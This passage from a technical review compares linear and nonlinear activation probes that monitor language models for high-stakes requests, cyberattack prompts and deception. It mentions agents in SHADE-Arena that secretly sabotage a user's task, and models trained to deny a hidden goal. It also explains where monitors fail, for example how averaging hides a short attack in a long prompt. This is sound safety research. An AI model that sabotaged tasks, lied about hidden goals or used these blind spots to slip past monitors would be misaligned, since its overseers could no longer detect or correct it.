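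score = Σⱼ αⱼ (vᵀhⱼ), where αⱼ = exp(qᵀhⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(qᵀhᵢ)

Here hⱼ is the activation vector of token j. With a one-token prompt, the token's weight α would be 1 and the attention probe would be a linear probe. The attention probe's advantage on longer prompts comes from selecting tokens, so the advantage is not evidence that any single vector encodes the concept nonlinearly.

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling methods on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, all with linear token scores. The averaging probe had 8,192 weights and the attention probe 16,384. They trained the probes on about 8,000 invented conversations and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and messages about mental health. The attention probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.916. Averaging was slightly worse, and reading the last token consistently performed badly.

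The attention probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, while the best language model judging the text caught 55%. A classifier based on word counts did far worse than the probe on the new datasets, so the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the target dataset noticeably improved the probes.

The choice of pooling method matters much more when the suspicious passage is a tiny part of the input. Suppose each token of an attack scores +5 and every other token −1. In a 200-token prompt that is half attack, the average is +2. If the same 100 attack tokens appear in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. Taking the maximum solves this but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold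 by chance, a 200-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.02% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems at Google DeepMind when they built detectors of cyberattack requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes only on about 3,200 shorter prompts. The weighted error in the table covers nine test sets and gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

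| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
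| Gemini 2.5 Flash judging the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The two linear detectors differ only in how they pool scores after training. One misses almost every long attack and the other almost none, but on short attacks they are within about two points of each other. The attention probe with short windows computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It performs nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

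These results don't isolate the value of nonlinearity, because the attention probes differ from the linear probes in two ways. They pool tokens with attention, and before pooling they pass each token's activations through an MLP with two layers of 100 units. Gemini had the lowest error of any single method when it judged the text itself. Using the probe for most prompts and Gemini only for the 8% on which the probe was least certain lowered the error further, though the error bars are wide.

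### Detecting deception

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, varied nonlinearity and pooling separately. Their linear and MLP probes read the same single token at the same six layers, with one probe per layer. Two other probes read all the tokens of the last exchange and all six layers together. One uses averages and covariances to summarise how the activations vary across tokens, and the other is a small transformer. The researchers trained all four types on 152,980 conversations labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicts something established earlier.

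| Probe | Parameters on Qwen | Validation AUROC: Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24,582 | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| MLP, 256 hidden units | 6.3 million | 0.956 | 0.982 | 0.917 |
| Covariance | 3.2 million | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Small transformer | 7.3 million | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Reading more tokens and layers improved the probes more than adding a hidden layer did. The covariance probe outperformed the MLP probes despite having half as many parameters, so parameter count is a poor predictor of a probe's performance.

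The nonlinear gain also depended on the training settings, which the researchers chose on Qwen and reused for the other models. On Kimi K3, the MLP scored 0.006 below the linear probe with these settings, but a different optimiser raised it to 0.946, which is 0.023 above the linear probe. The linear probe on Qwen was still improving at the highest learning rate tested, so the MLP's gain there may be partly due to insufficient tuning of the linear probe. Kramár and colleagues saw a more extreme case on Gemma-2-9B, where their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for an earlier study's logistic regression. They attribute the gap to training settings designed for larger probes.

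To test the probes under distribution shift, Hollinsworth and colleagues used SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent works on a user's task while secretly pursuing another. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". On most of the larger models, the four kinds of probe were within 0.05 AUROC of each other, so much of the advantage seen in validation disappeared. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probes caught more sabotage at a 1% false-alarm rate than any other detector.

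Kimi K3 was the exception, with scores of 0.89 for the linear probes, 0.94 for the MLP probes and 0.98 for the two broader probes. The MLP probes beat the linear probes by 0.05 on the new task after showing no gain in validation. Oldfield and colleagues' MLP probes on Qwen3-30B showed the reverse pattern.

The best probe also beat the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.977. On Kimi K3, however, GPT-6.1 Sol caught more sabotage than any probe at the 1% rate, if its refusals to judge an action count as alarms.

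Adding a hidden layer to the probe made almost no difference in other work on truthfulness. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes for false statements in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.010. The wording around the input can matter far more. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested 2,000 linear deception probes and found that the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the training data, layer or pooling method.

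### Choosing a detector

Extra capacity helped most reliably when it let the detector find a short suspicious passage or combine evidence from several tokens. Adding a hidden layer to a probe on a fixed vector sometimes helped under distribution shift, as on ToxicChat and Kimi K3, and sometimes made no difference. Performance on held-out examples from the training source didn't predict which would happen. A sensible approach is to tune a linear probe first, including its layer and pooling, and to keep a nonlinear probe only if it also outperforms the linear one on data from a different source.

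A nonlinear probe that outperforms linear probes in every test may still reveal little about how the model encodes harm or deception. Oldfield and colleagues' probes read an average over tokens. If one token's vector contains feature a and another's contains feature b, the average contains both, and a quadratic term can multiply them. The probe then benefits from a combination that may not exist in any single vector in the model. Comparing linear and MLP probes on individual tokens would avoid this problem, though the MLP could still be combining two features that the model stores separately.

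A much simpler readout can match a large probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Their probe, a small transformer with 7.6 million parameters, separated false denials from honest ones with a median AUROC of 0.908. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" achieved 0.913 without a probe.
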